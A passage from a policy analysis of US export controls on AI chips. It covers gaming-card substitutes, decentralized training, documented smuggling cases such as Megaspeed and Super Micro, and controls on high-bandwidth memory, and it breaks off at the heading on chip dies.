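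## Whether frontier computing power can be built from uncontrolled hardware

Gaming graphics cards do much the same arithmetic as the chips in AI data centres, and American rules do not restrict most of these cards. A Chinese developer could in principle buy enough of them to match a data centre, much as Bruce Simpson set out to build a cruise missile from parts that anyone could buy. On present evidence, this would be a poor way to train a frontier model but a reasonable way to run one that somebody else had trained. The United States faced the same problem with supercomputers in the 1990s, and its controls failed.

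### How clusters overtook the supercomputer limits

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer faster than 195 MTOPS (the measure whose failure Lewis describes). Only a few such machines existed, and American firms had built almost all of them. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the increases that followed. The limit was 1,500 by 1994. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia it reached 7,000 in 1996, and by 2002 it was 190,000, almost a thousand times the original figure. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so ten years earlier it would have needed an export licence as a supercomputer.

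Officials based these limits largely on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 the industry expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, and the government set the limit at 28,000. The later limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a popular 32-processor server design. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that officials again justified that increase mainly by availability.

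Even a well-chosen limit applied only to single machines, and buyers had learned to link small ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" for this reason. Engineers had used readily available components to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force for China. Linking added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the computers. Much of the software was free online, and universities around the world taught the programming. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, where the limit also applied.

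The clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory said that running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer vendor's software did automatically. Some problems could not be split into pieces for many machines to solve at once, and a few military tasks needed answers faster than a cluster could produce them. GAO's experts thought a limit on single machines could still work for those tasks. They also considered controlling the network equipment that joins computers, but too many countries made it.

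GAO showed what a foreign weapons laboratory could do, but not that any had done it. The nearest evidence came from a House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox, which found in 1999 that Chinese users were linking lower-end machines to get more power. In a 1998 study for the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, American agencies gave few answers when asked which countries could use such computers for which military purposes. The limits clearly failed to keep computing power out of China, but how much that power helped Chinese weapons designers is unknown.

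In 2010 the US Air Force built a computing cluster from off-the-shelf parts. According to Graham (2010), *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input*, the Condor Cluster contained 1,716 PlayStation 3 game consoles and could perform about 500 trillion calculations a second, which made it roughly the 35th-fastest computer in the world. An Air Force announcement a few weeks earlier, Littell (2010), *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer*, listed 1,760 consoles and 168 graphics processors. The machine cost $2 million, while the cheapest comparable supercomputers cost $50 million to $80 million. But the Air Force had chosen tasks that suited the hardware, such as reconstructing pages of text with up to 30% of the characters missing. The project's director said it was not meant to compete with the largest general-purpose machines.

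### The chip thresholds and the gaming exception

Current rules for AI chips use total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) simplified the chip entry after one organization complained that only a few experts could follow the first version.

Under the October 2023 thresholds, BIS controls a chip meant for data centres if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second band covers some slower and less dense chips, which exporters may be able to ship by notifying BIS in advance instead of applying for a full licence.

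The density test stops a designer from getting under the limit by making chips smaller. An H100 scores 15,824. If it were split into four equal chips, each would score 3,956, and a customer could put all four in one server. Each chip would still have the H100's density of 19.4, so the rule would cover it.

The rules are more lenient for gaming cards. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt from this control if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. At 4,800 or above it is controlled, but exporters can use the notification procedure. The following table applies these rules to five Nvidia chips, using their speed at 16-bit arithmetic.

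| Chip | Trillion operations a second | TPP | Density | Treatment for China in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (data centre) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence |
| H100 (data centre) | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Licence |
| H20 (data centre) | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below the thresholds |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 330 | 5,280 | 8.7 | Notification |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 294 | 4,704 | 7.7 | Exempt as a gaming card |

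Nvidia designed two of these chips to stay under the thresholds. The 4090 D, made for China, is a slightly slower 4090 that falls 2% below the limit for gaming cards. The H20 is just under 2,400, the level at which the second band would have covered it. Nvidia's earlier chips for China had slower links instead, because the 2022 rules covered only chips with fast links to other chips. BIS dropped that test in 2023.

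TPP, like MTOPS, takes no account of how quickly a processor can fetch data from memory, a flaw that GAO's experts criticised in MTOPS in 2000. The H20 has 15% of an H100's TPP but more memory, 96 GB against 80 GB, and memory often matters more than arithmetic when a developer runs a finished model. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 despite its low TPP, a decision the government later softened.

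The gaming exception depends partly on how a company markets a product, much as the missile list's "specially designed" entries depend on a part's purpose. Nearly identical products can be classified differently under that test. By one account, Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre card, is equivalent to its RTX 6000 Ada, a card for desktop workstations.

Buyers can also change a card after the sale. Since late 2023, workshops in China have taken RTX 4090s apart, moved the processors to new boards with coolers that fit inside a server, and sold the rebuilt cards for AI work. Some later versions have 48 GB of memory, double the original amount. It is unclear how many cards the workshops have rebuilt. The 4090 has been above the export limit since November 2023, so their supply must be older stock and cards that reached China by other routes.

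### Matching 10,000 H100s with gaming cards

A Chinese company that wanted the equivalent of 10,000 H100s using only RTX 4090 Ds would need, on paper, about 33,600 cards (10,000 × 15,824 ÷ 4,704). Their total memory would be almost the same as the H100s', about 800 terabytes. At list prices the gaming cards would probably cost much less than the H100s, just as the Air Force's consoles cost less than specialized hardware.

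Each gaming card has less memory than an H100, however. A model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, takes up 140 GB at 16 bits each. That fits on two H100s or six gaming cards, but training needs several times as much memory. A developer using gaming cards therefore has to split the model into more parts, which have to exchange data constantly. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips in a training run updating one another several times a second.

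Gaming cards are worst at moving data between chips. An H100 can exchange 900 GB a second with other H100s in the same server, whereas a 4090 D has no such link and sends data through the computer's main board at up to 64 GB a second. Even with three or more gaming cards replacing each H100, the company would have about a quarter of the link capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, even in the best data centres, moving data between chips will start to constrain training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations.

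The gaming cards would draw about 14 megawatts, twice as much as the H100s, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. The extra demand would inconvenience a company with a good electricity supply but probably not stop it.

More cards also mean more breakdowns. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. If gaming cards failed at the same rate, 33,600 of them would interrupt a run about every hour and a half. They would probably fail more often, because manufacturers don't build them to run at full load for months.

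The total loss of efficiency is hard to estimate. Avraham and colleagues pooled mostly consumer cards over the internet and got 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre. At that rate the company would need about 53,000 cards. If it only matched the best clusters of 2000, which reached a third, it would need about 100,000. Both rates come from systems very different from the one the company would build, so these estimates are rough.

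Ten thousand H100s are also well short of the frontier. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the computing power of the largest data centres at about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Matching that would take a million 4090 Ds on paper, and a single buyer could hardly order that many without attracting attention.

The company would face a legal problem much sooner, because BIS's definition of a supercomputer counts 32-bit arithmetic, which gaming cards do quickly. About 2,700 RTX 4090 Ds in one place would meet the definition, so suppliers who knew about the machine would need a licence to sell cards for it. But the definition applies only to machines within a limited space, so a company that spread its cards over several buildings might escape it.

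In the 1990s, officials kept raising the limit because ordinary computers kept reaching it. BIS has so far left the limit for gaming cards at 4,800, even though it constrains Nvidia's best ones, so the comparison with the 1990s is less discouraging for the controls than it first looks. If BIS keeps it there, uncontrolled cards will fall further behind data-centre chips with each generation. It takes about three 4090 Ds to match an H100 on paper and between seven and eight to match its successor, the B200. The limit also restricts Chinese gamers to cards of roughly 2022 performance. Nvidia has an interest in having it raised, as computer makers did in the 1990s.

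### Training over the internet

A developer who cannot gather enough chips in one place might spread the work over chips that belong to many owners and are connected by the internet. The usual training method would be far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculated that participants with ordinary home connections, uploading 60 megabits a second, would need about eight days for each exchange of updates to a model of 671 billion parameters. A full training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take some 5,000 years.

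Engineers have greatly reduced the data that participants must exchange to train a model together. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant trained a complete copy of the model alone for about twenty minutes at a time, then sent the others a summary of its changes, compressed more than 146-fold. The exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94% of their time computing. Each participant needed a connection of about 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which many offices have.

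Avraham and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, instead cut the model into seven consecutive stages so that no participant had to hold all of it, which let them use cards with as little as 24 GB of memory. They compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Cards working on the same stage averaged 5% of their weights every twenty steps, in the background, so that no card had to wait for a slower one.

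These are the main runs that either group or Epoch AI describes:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved groups, up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved groups |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Open; up to 20 groups at a time |
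| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Open; about 60 outside machines at a time |

Covenant-72B was trained by strangers working over the internet, and it was the largest such run when its developers published it. On standard tests it did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size, which was released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. That is a respectable result for this kind of training, but it was well behind the frontier of 2026.

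Both 2026 runs relied on controlled chips. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant in Covenant-72B to have at least eight B200s, each of which scores more than seven times the 4,800 limit. Pluralis restricted outsiders to smaller cards, and 55% of the 330 contributing machines used the RTX 4090 or its successor, the 5090. But all five models of card in the fleet score above 4,800, so a Chinese volunteer could not simply have bought one from an American supplier. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory, many times what a home computer has, so the typical contributor was unlikely to be a gamer. Pluralis also ran 44 machines itself, including all those for the first and last stages.

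Pluralis received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted 208 of them. It turned most requests away because the run was full. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40 days without stopping the training. This is good evidence that a run on scattered consumer hardware can survive unreliable participants, which had been in doubt.

In December 2025 Epoch AI concluded that AI training runs over the internet had room to grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It estimated that the largest of them had used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest ordinary runs. Internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the frontier, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch AI doubted that internet runs would keep growing that fast. The Folding@home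 project, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached a speed that would allow a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the runs used to train models in 2023 and early 2024. A network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, might manage 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

The figures since then point to slower growth. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. That is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 took some fifteen months earlier, or growth of about fivefold a year. At that rate, training runs over the internet would keep pace with the frontier without gaining on it. But two runs are too few to establish a trend, and a single well-funded project could change the growth rate.

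Adding participants also wastes some of their work. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If the pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times the computing of a single data centre for the same result. But larger models suit Pluralis's method better, because as a model grows, the computing increases faster than the traffic between stages.

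The method has another advantage for a Chinese developer, because volunteers abroad could contribute controlled chips that never leave their homes or offices. This would amount to remote access without a cloud company. The November 2026 rule on data-centre rentals would probably not cover a volunteer with one card. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that governments can easily find training done in a few large data centres owned by a few companies, and that more dispersed training will be harder to find. The obstacle would be persuading enough foreigners to join, especially if the developer had to say who would get the model.

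A large company can also spread a training run across its own sites, connected by dedicated cables much faster than the public internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, although Epoch AI expects companies to build bigger single sites first. This could help a company that is short of electricity in one place, but it would not make up for a shortage of chips.

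### Running a model on shop parts

Running a model is far easier than training one, because the cards need to hold the weights but do not have to keep thousands of copies in step. A 70-billion-parameter model with its weights rounded to 4 bits each takes up 35 GB, which fits on two gaming cards. BigScience's *Petals* lets users with one consumer card each hold part of a model and pass the work along over the internet. It can run models of up to 405 billion parameters, and produces up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, about the speed of a fast reader. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a newer system that pools whatever machines a business already owns.

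These speeds suit a single user. A company serving millions of people would need many cards and would pay more for electricity because each one is less efficient. An army or an intelligence service might need far fewer. TPP limits therefore do little to stop a government from running a model once it has the weights, particularly as the exempt cards are quite good at this work.

Part of training now consists of running the model. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt many problems, score the attempts and adjust the weights to favour the better ones. Each machine can make its attempts alone, with a slightly outdated copy of the model, and needs to send back only the text. For INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion parameters, the American company Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines over the internet. According to Epoch AI, making the attempts took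 four times as much computing as adjusting the weights. If developers keep shifting effort towards reinforcement learning, scattered gaming cards will be able to do a larger share of the work. A developer would still need a strong model to start from, and INTELLECT-2 started from one that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained and published.

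## How finished AI chips reach barred buyers

A Chinese developer that finds gaming cards too weak can try to get controlled chips instead, and many of those chips have evidently reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had supplied about a third of the country's AI computing power by the end of 2025. The estimate could be far off, because much of the evidence consists of accusations that no court has judged, but more is known about how the chips get there.

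### The route

Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell these to data centres, cloud companies and resellers. A smuggler buys through a company outside China that seems to have a use for servers, with papers that name it as the final user. The server maker ships to that company or to a warehouse it chooses, where someone may repack or relabel the machines. A freight forwarder then sends them on under a false description. Malaysia and Thailand have been popular stops. Until November 2026 AI chips could generally go there without a licence unless the buyer had its headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, so a convincing false buyer could get them without one.

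C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight chips.

Sellers inside China can trade fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. Epoch AI cites Wall Street Journal reporters who found more than 70 distributors advertising online in 2024, and a New York Times reporter who counted nearly 100 shops. Many offered a few dozen chips at a time, though one vendor described a single order of 2,000. Prices could reach one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Some buyers are public bodies. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought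 at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Companies with no credentials for the work supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

### The American cases

The best-established facts come from the Operation Gatekeeper investigation, because two defendants admitted guilt. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, the H100's successor. More than $50 million in payment for the chips came by wire transfer from China.

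The $160 million overstates the value of the chips that reached China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s that did, based on the plea agreement. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by two of its other cases, they would have cost about $44 million. The authorities also seized more than $50 million worth of chips.

Prosecutors charged two other men in the same operation, and their cases were still undecided in January 2026. One allegedly had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The shipping papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. The other man allegedly agreed to tell the people inspecting the goods not to say that the shipment was going to China.

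The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a smaller scheme. In an indictment unsealed in November 2025, prosecutors alleged that four people bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never sold a property, and sent them through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly got 400 A100s into China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators also stopped a shipment of ten supercomputers containing H100s and another of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China.

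In a much larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China through a sham company in South-East Asia. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors did not name Super Micro as a defendant.

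The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers sold to the intermediary, reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth went on to China in April and May 2025. They give no figure for the rest, but allege that most of it followed, because the intermediary could not have stored or used so many machines. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred. It is hard to believe that they stayed there, though the calculation does not show where they went.

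In March 2026 prosecutors also accused three other men of a conspiracy that seems to have delivered no servers. According to Gerut, they allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them containing chips that needed an export licence for China, and named false buyers in Thailand. A company's compliance checks blocked the purchase, and an order for 500 more servers also failed. When one of the men drafted a pitch to potential partners, another allegedly replied: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." As of May, the government had until June to bring formal charges. If the messages are genuine, prosecutors have direct evidence of what the exporters knew, which they often lacked in missile cases.

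In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first cloud partners in the region, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI estimates that the case involves about 10,000 chips.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, bought more Nvidia chips than anyone else in South-East Asia. According to Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, it was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. In March 2023 it took its present name and passed to a holding company owned by Alice Huang, who became its managing director.

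In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for AI chips sold to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. About three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership moved to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, according to New York Times reporting that McGuire cites. Megaspeed had no customers and had never run a data centre, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then became its main customer, and lenders provided billions of dollars. Suppliers shipped to Megaspeed without licences because it was formally a Singaporean company.

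By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. If Megaspeed was in fact controlled from China, its suppliers needed licences even for chips that never left Malaysia. If it was truly Singaporean, there would be an offence only if somebody moved chips to China or committed another breach, such as putting them to a forbidden end use.

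Some evidence suggests that Megaspeed is controlled from China. Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees, who said that most of the directors were in China. C4ADS traced a network of ultimate owners with possible ties to China, but did not confirm those ties.

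The evidence that chips moved is disputed. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), American officials opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang. Late in 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed's stock at the American government's request. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them later said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

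Nvidia has since said that it found "substantially" all the missing chips in other warehouses, and Jensen Huang has said that it "counted every one". The company has not said how many chips were in those warehouses. A count is also not conclusive. Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before inspections. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

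The affair became a political scandal in the autumn of 2026, after Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. American officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. He says that he does not believe she is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia opened an investigation into him on 8 November, and he was briefly absent as chief executive.

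On 23 November BIS put seven companies on the Entity List, including Megaspeed, its parent and an Alibaba-owned Singapore firm, citing the "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any diversion had taken place.

Loan documents provided stronger evidence that restricted chips reached China. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes filings in which a Shanghai company offered servers as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The hardware included a rack of 72 chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200. The rack was identified by its serial number and was in a data centre linked to Alice Huang. Jensen Huang once claimed that such racks, which are two metres tall and can weigh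 more than 1,500 kg, were too big to smuggle. i24NEWS's *Firms tied to Alice Huang listed $270 million in AI servers* (2026) reports on a larger set of equipment in China. Neither report shows that the machines came from Megaspeed.

The biggest allegation, and the hardest to check, comes from two people who know Alice Huang. They told The Information, a technology news site, that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments that took about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald notes that nobody knows how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

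### The testimony

Jensen Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors on 1 December 2026 and testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He admitted that smuggling was happening, but said it happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers. He said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said of the end users that "obviously they're not my customers", Mollman and Feldman report.

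He told the senators that he had probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025 and had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire thought he was evasive about how many chips Megaspeed had received. Nvidia was still looking into some of Megaspeed's affiliates, which it had learned about from recent press reports.

In May 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of diversion. In March 2026, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026), two senators asked the Commerce Secretary to find out whether his remarks had influenced decisions to license sales to China. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

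Much may depend on the knowledge standard. Megaspeed was a new company with little money and no customers, and it had changed hands three weeks after a rule that would have barred its previous owner, so a supplier had plenty to ask about. But BIS did not publish its detailed warning signs for AI chips until May 2025, some 18 months after Nvidia had certified Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

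### The gap inside the United States

Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies after June 2025. McGuire suggests that one of those companies may have been Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers, and Inspur is on the Entity List.

A sale between two companies inside the United States is not normally an export, and American rules do not stop Chinese-owned firms there from buying AI chips. A chip supplier could therefore sell to Aivres without a licence, although it could not have sold to Inspur in China. Aivres could then ship the finished servers abroad on the same terms as any other American exporter. If the customer was based in Singapore on paper, that shipment did not need a licence either. Nobody had to relabel or misdescribe the goods, and the only false statement, if there was one,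 was about who controlled the customer.

The November 2026 licence rule should make the second step harder. Chinese-owned firms in the United States can still take the first.

### How many chips

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to handle, extrapolating both figures from press reports. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up 10% of the capacity for training models that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* projected the CNAS figure for 2024 through 2025.

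Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips allegedly diverted or missing in known cases, then adjusted for false accusations and undiscovered cases. On the Chinese side, it counted sellers, as CNAS had, and added a share for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. It expressed the results in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about two and a half H100s.

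Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend most on the share that investigators are assumed to catch. If they have found 100,000 chips and that is a quarter of the trade, the total is 400,000. If it is a tenth, the total is a million, and if it is four fifths, the total is 125,000. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are a loose guide to smuggled servers.

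| Source | Period | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates differ less than they seem to. CNAS covered one year and counted chips. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk covered two years, and their chip counts are fairly close, at 466,000 and 378,000. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were the newer Blackwells.

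The agreement is weak confirmation, though, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers for half of its calculation. The other half relies on a list of known cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which 252,000 come from the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations. If Nvidia really has found all of Megaspeed's chips, that total falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that none of those chips went to China, so its final estimate would fall by less.

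Customs statistics offer a more independent check. Isabel Juniewicz reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips at the prices in the Super Micro case. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of the servers may have held no restricted chips, but a gap this wide is hard to explain without some smuggling. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* summarises a Financial Times investigation that used sales contracts, company documents and interviews to reach its figure of $1 billion for three months of 2025.

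In arguing for the controls, McGuire assumes that smuggling is small compared with China's shortage of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power but increased China's supply by about half. Chips sold in lots of a few dozen would also be less useful for training a frontier model than the same number in one data centre. The Shanghai rack suggests some buyers are getting larger systems.

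### Smuggling of a listed item

Most of this trade is smuggling of goods on the control list. In the American cases, somebody allegedly lied at almost every step, and nobody is accused of designing a chip to stay below a control threshold or of assembling a data-centre chip from shop-bought parts. Among the missile cases, the trade resembles the illegal export of carbon fabric for Condor II far more than Bruce Simpson's purchases on eBay.

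Ordinary commercial trade still hides the smugglers. So many new companies are buying AI servers that another one in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur attracts little attention. Russia's suppliers use trading companies in Hong Kong in the same way. Ukrainian citizens have sued Texas Instruments, AMD and Intel in Texas over parts found in Russian weapons, and the companies argue that they did not make the sales.

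AI servers ought to be much easier to police than missile parts, because AI processors are a tiny share of the nearly one trillion chips sold worldwide each year. The shipments C4ADS found were also worth about fifty times as much, on average, as those investigators traced to Russia. But the alleged Super Micro scheme went ahead for months, even though anyone could have compared the orders with Thailand's data-centre capacity. BIS put shipments to the intermediary on hold long before the indictment, which suggests that officials can spot such a buyer, though not always in time.

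Aivres's purchases in the United States appear to have been lawful, so stopping them would have required a change in the rules rather than more investigators. Megaspeed's ownership makes its case less clear, since a court might find that it was a Chinese company all along or that it had found a legal way around the October 2023 rule.

Losing a smuggling route should also hurt a Chinese AI developer more than a Russian missile plant, which can often buy an equivalent part elsewhere. Without Blackwell chips, the developer has to make do with Huawei's processors or the older Nvidia chips that Washington allows it to buy. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington permitted those sales in December 2025.

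## Controls on memory, chip dies and machine parts

Huawei's processors can replace smuggled Nvidia chips only if Huawei can get high-bandwidth memory and dies, the cut pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A Chinese factory making the dies also needs machines full of specialised parts. American controls now cover all of these, much as the missile list covered gyroscopes and jet engines as well as finished missiles. The trade in machine parts looks most like the trade that missile officials struggled to police.

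### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) when the US government decided to control it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) put HBM on the control list because advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. The entry covers stacks that can move more than 2 gigabytes of data per second for each square millimetre they occupy. Nvidia had been able to make slightly slower processors for China, but memory makers were not producing any type of HBM below this limit.

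The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and sellers had until 31 December to comply with the HBM part. In March 2025, CSIS estimated that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for more than a year of production, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). To build a stock of that size, Huawei had probably been buying for much longer than the four-week grace period. MEXC reports that Samsung and SK Hynix say they stopped doing business with Huawei after earlier restrictions, which suggests that some of the memory came through other companies.

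The HBM entry also leaves out memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor, because the rules for processors cover the combined product. The H20s that Nvidia sold in China, for example, came with their HBM attached. Removing the memory for use elsewhere would be delicate work, but a buyer who wanted to run models could use the chip as it came.

China's own production is small. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's leading memory maker, has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's B200. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in early 2024. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, October 2026) reported that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable. Reuters' sources put the figure at just over 20%,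 according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026). At those rates CXMT must make three to five units for each one it can sell. A company with access to foreign suppliers would be unlikely to start production with so little usable output, and Hess links the decision to a memory shortage in China and to restrictions on importing equipment.

Huawei may have another source of HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume, but that Huawei is shipping its own without saying who makes it. If a Chinese factory makes it, the control has sped up the development of a domestic substitute, as Lewis would expect. If Huawei is drawing on old foreign stock, the supply will run out. A foreign company may also still be selling to an intermediary.

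HBM has almost no civilian market in which a buyer could hide. It is used in data-centre processors and a few other specialised chips, and its makers sell large quantities to a small number of chip designers and packaging companies, so an unknown buyer ordering 100,000 stacks would stand out. The main substitute is the graphics memory in gaming cards, which is much slower. The memory on an RTX 4090 moves about 1,000 GB a second, compared with 3,350 GB on an H100. The missile parts most like HBM are the specialist products that went into Condor II, which few companies could have supplied.

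### Dies for a hidden customer

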